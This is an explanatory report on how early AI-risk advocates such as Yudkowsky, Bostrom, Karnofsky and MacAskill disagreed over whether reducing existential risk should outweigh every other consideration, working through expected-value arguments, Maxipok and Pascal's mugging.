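# Should saving the world come first? The dispute among early AI-risk advocates over existential risk as a primary motive

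## What the dispute is about and who took part

Around 2000, a small group of programmers, writers and philosophers, most of whom knew one another through internet mailing lists, began to argue that artificial intelligence could one day end humanity. Most of them still think so, but they came to disagree about what role that belief should play in a person's life and thinking, and in the organisations they built.

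Early AI-risk advocates used "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. This report distinguishes three positions on it. The priority view is that reducing existential risk should dominate all other considerations when deciding what to do. The plural view is that it is one weighty consideration among several, none of which settles every decision. The indirect view is that saving the world may well be the most important goal, but works badly as a constant motive or a rule for making decisions.

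Suppose an AI safety institute offers a researcher a job, and she believes that taking it would slightly lower the risk of extinction. But she has promised her current lab that she will stay until a long study ends, and the new job is a day's travel from her ill father.

If she holds the priority view, she asks which choice lowers the risk more. Her promise and her father matter only insofar as they affect that risk. People who break their word lose the trust they need for the work, and someone sick with worry about a parent does poor research. If taking the post would still lower the risk more, she takes it. On the plural view, her promise and her father matter apart from any effect on extinction risk. She might still go if the institute badly needed her in particular, but if going would reduce the risk only slightly, she could stay without making a mistake. On the indirect view, she may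 agree that nothing matters more than preventing extinction, but think that people who settle such questions by asking what would save the world tend to choose badly. So she finishes what she promised to finish, looks for work she understands and cares about, and expects this to help prevent extinction.

She could stay where she is on any of these views, so her choice alone would not show which one she holds. The views differ more clearly over honesty. Suppose the institute wants her to keep quiet about a flaw in its plans, and she is convinced that silence would bring in money for work that lowers the risk. The priority view gives her a reason to stay silent, perhaps a sufficient one. On the plural view, honesty matters in its own right, and the money may not outweigh it. On the indirect view, she should be suspicious of her own conviction.

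The usual way to put numbers on such a choice is to calculate its expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. To use invented figures, if her move had a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing eight billion deaths, it would save 800 lives in expectation. The total is vastly larger if one also counts everyone who might live later, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in his argument for the priority view. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, did not accept that step. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), a transcript of a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, he says it is very contentious to value causing a future person to exist in the same way as saving a life now, and he calls the estimates of how many such people there could be guesswork.

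Expected-value reasoning is often paired with consequentialism, the family of moral theories in which acts are right or wrong because of their results. But accepting or rejecting consequentialism does not settle the dispute. A consequentialist can hold the indirect view, believing that keeping promises out of habit has better results than recalculating each time. Someone who rejects consequentialism can still think extinction is so terrible that preventing it nearly always comes first.

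### Four meanings of "putting it first"

People in this argument often misunderstand each other because "putting existential risk first" can mean at least four things: ranking it strictly above all other concerns, giving it very large weight, having it as one's main personal motive, or making it an organisation's sole mission.

Under a strict ranking, family, promises and candour can only break ties until someone has dealt with the risk. Giving the risk a very large but finite weight leads to similar choices in most cases, but not when the probabilities are very small. Suppose the researcher's chance of preventing extinction falls to one in a hundred billion, so that the expected saving, counting only people now alive, drops from 800 lives to 0.08. She can now keep her promise if she gives extinction a finite weight, but a strict ranking still requires her to break it, because any reduction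 in the risk takes priority over everything ranked lower.

Promises complicate this further. Yudkowsky published an essay called "Prices or Bindings?" on 21 October 2008. A summary that MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Prices or Bindings?*, reposted for a later discussion opens by asking whether an ethical rule only puts a high price on breaking it or is binding. A large enough stake could justify breaking a promise on the first view but not on the second. Someone who considers promises binding could therefore put preventing extinction ahead of her career, her comfort and every other ordinary interest, and still refuse to break her word for it. One reader in that discussion did not want every promise to include an exception for when one's future self thinks it stupid, because oaths would then have too little force.

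Motive is also a separate matter, because it concerns what drives a person, not how much anything is worth. In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, Gordon Seidoh Worley (2026) describes deciding in the summer of 2001, at 19, to orient his life around saving the world from superintelligent AI. Twenty-five years later he has stopped, having given up the idea that he will be the one to save it. He still thinks the world needs saving from that threat, and he still writes to his representatives about it.

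Nate Soares, who later led MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wanted to save the world years before he thought about existential risk. *On saving the world* describes how he resolved as a teenager to do it by redesigning the world's governments, and how he spent years working on that. By July 2013 he had come to agree with MIRI's conclusions. He writes that he "was not a zealot, in practice", that he pursued the project alongside an otherwise normal life, and that most of his friends would have been surprised to hear of it. This is his own account, but it is possible to have a consuming ambition without strictly ranking it above everything else.

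Conversely, a person could give extinction overwhelming weight and still spend her days on ordinary work. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The mind-killer* pointed out that if every farmer quit to study artificial intelligence, everyone would starve. Someone's best contribution to reducing existential risk might be to go on writing billing software for health insurers, since that helps create the wealth that pays for specialists. The programmer Wei Dai made a choice of roughly this kind. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), he recalls that he began to worry about an AI takeover as a first-year student, after reading a Vernor Vinge novel. He assumed that plenty of smarter and harder-working people would take up the problem, and went into cryptography to help indirectly by making networks more secure. Much later he traded full time for two or three years and put his intellectual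 interests almost entirely aside.

An organisation's mission commits its staff to very little outside working hours. Firefighters, for example, can work for a brigade that exists to put out fires without putting that work above their children. In a video that went online in 2011, which a commenter transcribed under Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Yudkowsky describes his institute as an organisation "whose mission is 'build a friendly AI'", meaning a superhuman AI with goals that are good for humanity. He adds that it had other concerns, such as getting more people to work on the problem. Karnofsky similarly limited the role of GiveWell's recommendations. In an edited email exchange with Yudkowsky that MIRI (2014) published, he describes them as a product for donors who know little about the options. He writes that he would have found it less frustrating if LessWrong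 readers had simply told him that they had studied MIRI for a long time and knew enough to choose differently.

A conversation from October 2025 shows how easily these meanings are confused. Cade Metz, a reporter for *The New York Times*, asked several veterans of the community why it was rational to live one's whole life trying to stop AI from killing everyone, even if the probability was low. Zack M. Davis, a writer and one of those veterans, published the transcript. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, rejected both premises. He said that the probability was not low and that "People do other things in their life"; even Yudkowsky wrote Harry Potter fan fiction. This is a fair reply to a charge of total devotion, but it leaves open what Yudkowsky or anyone else would do when those other things interfered with the work on AI. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher,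 added that someone could think the danger very probable and also think that nothing anyone did would help.

Later in the same conversation, Taylor said that around 2016 and 2017 many people around her talked as though they needed high dedication, and needed to modify their own minds, for a "special mission to save the world". This seems to conflict with Vassar's remark, but both could be right, since Vassar was speaking of people in general and Taylor of one circle in those years. Still, the personal motive was evidently real for some of those involved, whatever they thought about rankings and weights.

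### The lists, sites and organisations

The earliest meeting place was the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for life extension, nanotechnology and machine intelligence gathered in the 1990s. SL4, a smaller list on which Yudkowsky was a central figure, focused more narrowly on superhuman intelligence. The two lists shared members, including Wei Dai, who posted to the Extropians from 1997 to 2003 and to SL4 from 2002 to 2008, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Worley reached SL4 through the technology news site Slashdot, then nanotechnology, then the Extropians.

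In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became MIRI in 2013. Dai writes, in the discussion under his 2025 post, that Yudkowsky first wanted to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, assuming it would have good values by default. By 2001 the aim had changed, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* analysed what design features a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology might differ from a human's. In 2004 Dai urged the Institute to put more of its resources into publicising the dangers of unsafe AI. So within a few years of the Institute's founding, people who shared the worry were arguing over what to do about it.

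Yudkowsky began writing in 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a site about errors in human reasoning, and in 2009 the discussion moved to a new site, LessWrong. Readers of his essays there, known as the Sequences, became the rationalist community. In the 2025 conversation, Metz recounted, partly from what Davis had told him, that Yudkowsky had complained on SL4 of lacking the people he needed and had decided to write a book on rational thinking. Metz also recalled that LessWrong at first banned discussion of existential risk. Taylor thought the ban made sense because it made the site look less like propaganda for Yudkowsky's views and more like an effort to improve people's thinking. In her interpretation, some sixteen years later, he expected that better thinking would lead people to agree with him about AI anyway.

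The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organisation that ran workshops on reasoning, grew out of the Singularity Institute in the early 2010s. Effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, took shape over the same years. People usually trace its origins to the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Vassar told Metz that his own circle had created it, because it amounts to being rational about philanthropy, but his claim is more about the movement's ideas than about who founded its organisations.

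### The participants

- Eliezer Yudkowsky is the self-taught AI theorist whose essays and institute started much of this. He never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.
- Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and gave the priority view its best-known academic defence.
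- Michael Vassar was the Singularity Institute's president by the time of GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post that counts him among the people there who thought analytically about doing as much good as possible.
- Wei Dai wrote a widely used cryptography library and proposed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin. He has long criticised the Institute's strategy.
- Holden Karnofsky assessed the Singularity Institute for GiveWell as a possible recipient of donations.
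- Anna Salamon co-founded CFAR and led it for years.
- Nate Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI.
- Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and described those years in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*.
- Ben Hoffman is an essayist and a critic of effective altruism. Davis copied him, along with Vassar and Taylor, on his letters to Metz.

Several of the sharpest critics on this list are as worried about AI as Yudkowsky is. Vassar told Metz that the probability of catastrophe was "essentially certainty". Taylor called the chance that a superintelligence would kill people "arguably high". Davis disagrees with Yudkowsky about many things, but said the risk still seemed real to him because he could check that part of the argument himself. Dai has been worried since college.

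Karnofsky was more of an outsider. His 2012 review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made a series of complaints about the organisation and its arguments. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, read a draft and largely accepted the criticism. He said the complaints were either correct, especially about the Institute's past competence, or mistaken for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained in writing.

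## The argument that existential risk outweighs every other consideration

Karnofsky mostly criticised one organisation, and the priority view could be right even if everyone who acts on it were incompetent. The best-known argument for the view is in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom starts from an estimate of how many people could one day live among the stars, and concludes that a utilitarian, someone who thinks we should bring about as much wellbeing as possible, ought to put all her efforts into reducing existential risk.

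### Bostrom's argument

The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10¹³ stars (a one followed by 13 zeros). Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation could run computers around each star at 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. On these figures, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each lived for a century, 10³⁸ fewer people would live for every century of delay in settling it, or about 10²⁹ fewer for every second. Bostrom also gives a much lower estimate based on biological humans. With ten billion of them around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and more than ten trillion lives would be lost with each second of delay. He accepts either figure, since his argument only requires that the number be huge.

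He gets from lost lives to lost value by assuming that these people would have lives worth living, that one person's welfare counts for no less because many others are also happy, and that welfare counts the same whenever it occurs. He thinks the argument still works if these assumptions are relaxed somewhat. Someone who values friendship or beauty as well as happiness can accept it, and so can someone who discounts the future to some degree.

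Bostrom argues that avoiding existential catastrophe matters more than speed, even though reaching the stars one second sooner would add more lives than any charity could save, because a delay would lose very little compared with never getting there. If the supercluster stayed habitable for a billion years and yielded the same value each year, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of the total. Cutting the probability of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would gain the same amount. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom says that a one-point cut is worth a delay of over ten million years. Any delay that people today could cause would last only years or decades. He therefore writes that, for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

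The phrase "astronomical waste" has since changed meaning. Bostrom used it for the value lost by settling space late. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic entry *astronomical waste*, writers who use it to argue for longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, usually mean the value lost by never settling space.

### Maxipok and the impartial good

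Bostrom also proposed a rule, Maxipok, that people who are not utilitarians can use. Under it, people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He named the rule in a 2002 article, "Existential Risks", and restated it in 2013 in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". He described it as a rule of thumb and added that there are clearly other moral ends.

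People who repeat the rule often drop the words about the impartial good, which limit when it applies. Someone aims at the impartial good when she gives no special weight to herself, her family or her own promises. A donor is usually trying to serve it when she chooses between charities, but not when she buys her daughter a birthday present, so Maxipok has no bearing on the present. Nor does it settle how much of her money should go to charity. Maxipok is therefore weaker than the priority view, which applies to every decision. The researcher with the ill father could follow Maxipok in all her charitable giving and still turn down the distant job.

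Maxipok leads to the priority view only if the impartial good outweighs personal claims when enough is at stake. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend something close to this premise in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They first argue that the best options available today are those with the best effects on the far future. They then argue that under any plausible moral theory, consequentialist or not, people should choose such options, since even theories that leave room for personal projects should require some sacrifice when the stakes are very high. This is plausible for modest sacrifices but less plausible for devoting a whole life to the far future, which many people who care about the future do not accept as a requirement.

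### One in a million, worked through

Impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happen about once every hundred million years. If each would kill everyone, a programme that deflected all of them for a century would cut the risk of extinction by about one in a million. Suppose a government can pay either for this programme or for a vaccine that is certain to save a million people now alive.

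If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the asteroid programme saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and the vaccine is far better. But in the 2013 article Bostrom also estimates how many people could live on Earth alone. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ of them. One millionth of that is ten billion lives, which makes the asteroid programme ten thousand times better than the vaccine.

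The size of this advantage depends on what else one assumes about the future:

| Assumption about future people | Expected future lives from the asteroid programme |
|---|---|
| All 10¹⁶ count fully | 10 billion |
| There is only a 1 per cent chance that the 10¹⁶ estimate is right, and otherwise no future lives | 100 million |
| Lives count for 1 per cent less with each year that passes before they begin | about 1,000 |
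| Humanity faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction in every later century | about 9,000 |
| The same, but with a 1 per cent chance that the later risk falls to zero | about 100 million |

Doubt about the number of future people hardly matters, since a 99 per cent chance of being wrong still leaves the asteroid programme a hundred times better than the vaccine. A small yearly discount matters enormously, because it removes nearly everyone who would live more than a few centuries from now. (Bostrom's tolerance for discounting depends on settling space fairly soon, while the discount is still mild.)

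People who think this century is dangerous may expect later ones to be dangerous too. If so, humanity probably has only about a thousand years left, and the expected gain from surviving this century is far less than 10¹⁶ lives. The gain can be that large only if there is some chance of reaching lasting safety. Many AI-risk advocates think there is, because they expect a well-designed superhuman AI to protect humanity from other dangers. The argument for astronomical stakes therefore assumes both that this century is dangerous and that later ones may be much safer.

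Yudkowsky's slogan for trusting such sums over one's feelings is "shut up and multiply". In a January 2008 essay, "Circular Altruism", he asks readers to choose between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90 per cent chance of saving 500. Most people prefer the certainty, although the gamble saves 450 lives on average. When he describes the same options as 100 certain deaths or a 10 per cent chance of 500 deaths, most prefer the gamble. Only the wording has changed, so at least one of these reactions must be wrong, and he thinks arithmetic is the better guide. He had earlier discussed a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

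These examples are good evidence that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the numbers involved. But in each one, the experimenter or essayist supplies the probabilities and the numbers of lives. Geologists can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact from craters. No comparable record exists for AI, and if the guesses being multiplied are bad, the result will be too.

### The emergency argument

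Those who expect an AI catastrophe within their own lifetimes can argue that existential risk comes first without appealing to future generations. If everyone alive may die soon, nearly everything people want depends on preventing that. For example, a parent's savings for her daughter's university fees are wasted if the daughter dies at twelve. The argument doesn't rely on tiny probabilities either. If there is a one in five chance that AI kills everyone within 20 years, the expected loss is 1.6 billion of the people alive now.

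In 2003 Bostrom also made a more cautious argument that considered only existing people. If nobody then alive would live to benefit from space settlement, he wrote, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of six billion people. That would be a very large disaster, but on the same broad scale as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who cared only about existing people should therefore regard existential risk as "a very important but not completely dominating concern", and might do more good working on another problem if she had the right skills.

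He then added that new technology might let some people now alive live for an extremely long time, and he thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1 per cent. This raises what existing people could lose through extinction, but it also gives them a reason to hurry, because they may die of old age before the technology arrives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that safe superhuman AI would end all such deaths at once. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million existing people in expectation, which is as many as die in 16 months. If only existing people count, that cut therefore justifies a delay of 16 months, whereas Bostrom had allowed over ten million years on behalf of future people. The emergency argument and the argument from the far future both imply that extinction would be terrible, but they can lead to sharply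 different conclusions about whether to slow AI down.

The size of the danger to everyone also doesn't determine what any one person should do about it. Suppose the parent could cut the risk by one in ten million by working on AI safety. Her daughter's chance of survival would rise by the same amount, and the parent could probably do more for her by buying a better car seat. The work would save about 800 lives in expectation, but nearly all of them would be strangers' lives. The emergency argument can justify government action without any unusual ethics, but it gives one person a reason to reorganise her life only if she gives a good deal of weight to people she will never meet.

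### Karnofsky's adjustment for rough estimates

Karnofsky had heard people argue that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best ones to support, because with so much at stake any imaginable chance of success would be enough. He replied in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to acting on a rough estimate as though it were a careful one, but did not reject the aim of doing the most expected good.

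One of his examples is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. If the site used plain averages, a beer with three five-star reviews would beat one with hundreds of very good ones. Instead, it treats every beer as though it began with ten reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average. Three five-star reviews then raise a beer only to 3.97, while a hundred raise it to 4.88. The ten imaginary reviews serve as a prior, which is what one should believe before seeing evidence about the particular case.

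Karnofsky applies the same idea to estimates of how much good an action will do. Suppose that the value of actions in general follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone then estimates the value of one action as m, and the error in that estimate is also normal, with variance s². Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. The best final guess is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by one divided by its variance. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/s², and the result simplifies to

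m / (1 + s²).

If the estimate is 10, an error variance of 1 gives a final guess of 5, an error variance of 9 gives 1, and an error variance of 100 gives about 0.1. So a charity that looks ten times better than a typical good one may deserve almost no extra credit if the calculation behind it is rough enough.

This result depends heavily on the bell curve, which falls off extremely fast. Under Karnofsky's prior, a value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0, so almost any other explanation for the estimate is more believable. A Cauchy distribution looks similar near the middle but has much heavier tails. Under a standard Cauchy prior, a value of 10 is only about 100 times less likely than 0, and an estimate of 10 with an error variance of 9 shrinks to about 7, compared with 1 under the bell curve.

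The eradication of smallpox favours a prior with heavier tails than a bell curve. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and an international campaign had wiped it out by 1980. Someone who fitted a bell curve to the good that ordinary acts do would have thought such a campaign practically impossible. But GiveWell had found that the closer its staff looked at promising estimates, the more unjustified optimism they uncovered, which favours a sceptical prior of some kind.

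Toby Ord, a founder of the charity-recommending group Giving What We Can, replied under the post that he agreed with adjusting for priors and that his group already did so informally. But he denied that normal or log-normal priors were right in extreme cases. (A log-normal prior is a bell curve for the logarithm of the value, and has a heavier upper tail than a normal prior.) Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the choice of prior matters even for ordinary health charities. He assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved by treating a parasitic disease described the top 5 per cent of charities doing such work. A typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if most of them lay within a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, or about $4,500 if they were spread over a ten-thousandfold range.

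Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than his formula. He said he would probably still oppose taking such estimates literally even if the mathematics turned out to be flawed, and he later developed this attitude into "cluster thinking", which limits how much any single argument can influence a decision. Amodei commented on the post that maximising expected value may be the right goal, but that writing down probabilities and payoffs is often a poor way to reach it. His objection seems the hardest part of the case to refute, since it does not depend on the shape of anyone's prior.

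### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky had described an extreme version of the problem in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people unless he gets it. He is almost certainly lying. But however small the chance that he is telling the truth, he can name enough victims that a person who always follows expected value would have to pay him.

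Assuming that the stranger is very probably lying does not help much. If he claims that paying him would do a million units of good and there is a 99.99 per cent chance that he is wrong, the expected gain is still 100 units. Karnofsky instead supposes that the error in the claim is as large as the claim itself, so that a claim of size X has an error variance of X². His adjustment then gives an expected gain of X/(1 + X²). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of a million to about a millionth, so the reason to pay weakens as the claim grows.

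The protection weakens again when the prior has heavier tails. Under the standard Cauchy prior, the adjusted value stops falling and settles just below 1, however large X becomes. Under a prior with still heavier tails, it can grow without limit, in which case the mugger's argument succeeds. GiveWell's formula therefore shows which prior beliefs would justify ignoring extravagant claims, but it does not prove that such claims deserve to be ignored.

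Yudkowsky thinks that paying the mugger is a mistake, and he denies that his own case for working on AI has the same form. He has said that people worried about existential risk should not argue from tiny probabilities of enormous effects, because some ways of reducing the risk have at least a moderate chance of working. In 2013, when a critic brought up a video that supposedly defended his institute with such an argument, he promised to disown the argument if it gave Friendly AI no better than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. Those who think catastrophe likely tend to agree, since they see themselves as acting on a large probability, as a doctor does when treating a patient with a 50 per cent chance of dying.

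This is a good reply about the size of the danger, but the argument also needs a probability that one's own work will help, and that can be tiny even if doom is nearly certain. Someone who thinks catastrophe likely could answer by looking at the whole effort. Suppose a thousand researchers together have a 1 per cent chance of preventing extinction. Each of them adds, on average, one chance in 100,000, which is worth 80,000 existing lives. The individual probability is small because many people share the work, just as one vote is unlikely to decide an election. This reasoning requires no extravagant beliefs, but someone still has to defend the 1 per cent. That figure estimates whether a research programme will work, which is the kind of rough estimate that Karnofsky wanted to shrink.

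### The 2014 conversation

Karnofsky discussed the argument with its supporters in January 2014, in a conversation transcribed in Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*. He doubted the value of the far future but agreed to assume that it was worth some enormous number of lives, N. Yudkowsky made one correction. He thought saving a life was better than creating one, but by less than a factor of ten.

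The three still disagreed about what to do. Karnofsky drew a graph of living standards and human control over the environment, which was flat for most of history and then rose sharply after the Industrial Revolution. Nobody really knows why this rise happened, he said, so we should not assume that it would start again if something stopped it. A pandemic or climate disaster that killed far fewer than everyone could still end it for good. He therefore saw little use in separating existential risks from "global catastrophic risks", the broader class of events that would do unprecedented damage worldwide.

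Muehlhauser objected that GiveWell was investigating catastrophes that mattered little if most of the value lay in the far future. Yudkowsky argued that an event with a 90 per cent chance of permanently ending humanity's expansion was 90 times worse than one with a 1 per cent chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought that such probabilities were generally low and that nobody could estimate them precisely enough for the distinction to be useful. He and Yudkowsky agreed almost entirely on climate change. Both thought that it was very unlikely to end civilisation permanently, and that most of its danger to the far future lay in that small chance.

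Yudkowsky then drew a diagram with two routes from the present to the stars, one through business as usual and one where "something weird happens". He said that people who worry most about existential risk expect both the great dangers and the great successes to come by the weird route, for example through an AI that improves itself. Karnofsky's approach made more sense if present trends mostly continued. Karnofsky had said that humanity was doing well as long as nothing crazy happened.

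Karnofsky granted, at least provisionally, that the future has astronomical value, but he favored protecting economic and scientific progress against a wide range of shocks rather than putting AI first. He also took an interest in geoengineering in case climate change proved worse than expected. His example is important for the priority view because it shows that the size of the future does not favor any particular cause without a further view about what is likely to go wrong.

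### Whether survival is all that matters

MacAskill has since challenged the priority view from a position much closer to Bostrom's. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), he and Guive Assadi accept that the far future matters most, but deny that reducing existential risk is the only good way to improve it. They published the paper through Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

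Their model divides the effect of any action into two parts. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does nothing useful, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if one takes the action. The gain from acting is then

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. On Maxipok, only the first term should matter much in practice.

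MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which reducing existential risk clearly does not outweigh everything else. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk that they will do so this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would make the world permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, and so make the future 5 per cent worse. If a good future is worth 100, removing the risk adds 1 and the loss of freedom and diversity subtracts 5, so the expected value of the future falls from 99 to 95. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the world government, because a 5 per cent loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

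The answer depends on how large the risk is. If the chance of extinction were 50 per cent, the same government would raise the expected value from 50 to 95, and so would be the better choice under MacAskill and Assadi's own formula. People who think extinction very likely can therefore accept the model and still put survival first in most cases, though even they would have reason to look for a way to survive without losing the 5 per cent.

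Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, and if nothing we did could lead to one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom had suggested that any reasonably good civilisation might gradually find its way to the best kind of society, which would be one reason to believe something like Dichotomy. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what was right and not care, or could deliberately avoid learning it.

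Someone could also defend Dichotomy by claiming that value has an upper limit, and that any decent future comes close to it. But there seems to be no matching limit on how bad things can get, and a civilisation that did some good could also do almost any amount of harm. Another defence is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than the alternatives, so a civilisation either finds it or achieves almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi are unsure whether this is true, but do not think it is enough to establish Dichotomy, because different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. Some may use their share well and others badly, and the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes.

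The effects of everything except existential catastrophes might still fade over millions of years, but MacAskill and Assadi think it at least as likely as extinction that some values or institutions will become permanent this century. An AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of itself and checking them against one another. Groups that settle distant star systems might be able to defend them for ever. MacAskill and Assadi therefore want altruists to work on "grand challenges", events in which human decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. These would include preventing extinction, deciding who governs AI and deciding what rights digital minds should have.

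The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* and expects more value to be lost through moral errors than through extinction. He worries particularly about the treatment of animals and digital minds, because almost every past society did terrible things without recognising them as wrong. This is a stronger objection to worrying only about extinction than to Maxipok. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a future that permanently loses most of its value through cruelty, so Maxipok already covers it.

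Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has argued against strict versions of Maxipok, thought that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked too strong a version. In his comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he pointed out that a rule of thumb cannot be false, only worse than some other rule, and that nobody had shown that pursuing grand challenges would work better than following Maxipok. He also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent mistakes that we can foresee would destroy more than 90 per cent of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes.

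Maxipok may also be easier for people to agree on. Governments with opposed ideas of a good society can all want to avoid extinction, but any plan to improve the values that last for ever has to start from somebody's values. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett (2025) gave a sample question for an Effective Altruism Forum debate on these priorities, which was whether any way of improving the future had as much moral support as reducing the risk of extinction. MacAskill and Assadi's proposals for delaying irreversible decisions come closest to having that much support, since people can agree to a delay even if they disagree about what should follow it.

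A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's short summary of the paper, raised a more basic objection, that Maxipok is useful only to someone who knows how to reduce existential risk. People who share that goal disagree about whether to stop AI development or to continue and solve the safety problem before someone more reckless builds a dangerous system. If they choose wrongly, they will increase the risk, and the expected harm will be on the same astronomical scale as the benefit that made the work seem so valuable.

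## What Yudkowsky wrote about his priorities, and what others report

Yudkowsky says he once made a mistake of this kind. As a teenager he set out to create superhuman intelligence as fast as possible, partly to save humanity from other dangers, and he later concluded that his plans would have killed everyone if they had worked. People who say that early AI-risk advocates put saving the world first usually have him in mind. How well that description fits him depends on which of its four meanings they intend, and on whether they rely on what he wrote or what others remember.

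### Serving humanity by building superintelligence

The earliest evidence is *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), a message that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list in November 1996, when he was 17. He advertised a web page that offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity, the creation of intelligence greater than any human's, as fast as possible. A month later, in *Re: Ethics* (1996), he answered someone who had attacked the "cult of self-sacrifice" and asked how anyone could love life without loving their own most. "Very easily," he wrote. "The only reason I'm still here is to serve humanity."

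In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky wrote that he intended to spend his life making the future he was sketching real. He did not ask the same of other people. In *Re: Having a life* (1999), he wrote that the wise choice for a specialist like him might not be wise for anyone else. He was annoyed by a society that taught people they would fail if they tried to change the world or sacrifice themselves.

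The longest statement from these years is in Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a manifesto for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity. He wrote that this should be a "major goal" for them, meaning one that leads a person to make new plans and look for opportunities. He roughly rated helping when a chance came along at 25 per cent, seeking chances out at 50, and planning and creating them at 80. A major goal can exist alongside others, and he welcomed people who were merely curious, or who wanted to become gods, as long as they thought everyone else could too.

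Yudkowsky noted that 150,000 people die every day, and he listed child abuse, poverty, torture and old age among the things he was working to stop permanently. He wrote that this work freed him from the background guilt of living in a rich civilisation. He conceded that he might be a fanatic, but promised not to be a stupid one who excuses bad thinking because it serves the cause.

Yudkowsky cared about human survival, but preventing extinction was not yet his highest aim. He argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. But he also thought that people might still share the goal of building a superintelligence even if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity. Dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnology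 war.

Yudkowsky also did not support every measure that might prevent a catastrophe. He expected nanotechnology to lead inevitably to a short, planet-wide war, yet he opposed banning or regulating it. Most of his reasons were practical. He thought, for instance, that a ban in democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. But he also thought that people could not trust themselves to steer the future by suppressing others' research.

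### The mistakes he described in 2008

Yudkowsky has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He explained what had changed in a series of essays in 2008. The essays rely on memory, which he warns is fallible, and he says he finds his old writing too painful to reread, but the messages from 1996 support the main point. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls encountering the idea of an intelligence explosion that year and knowing at once that he would spend the rest of his life creating one. He had earlier written that the strong exist to serve the weak. By 2008 he had softened this: "No one exists only to serve. But I tried, and I don't regret that."

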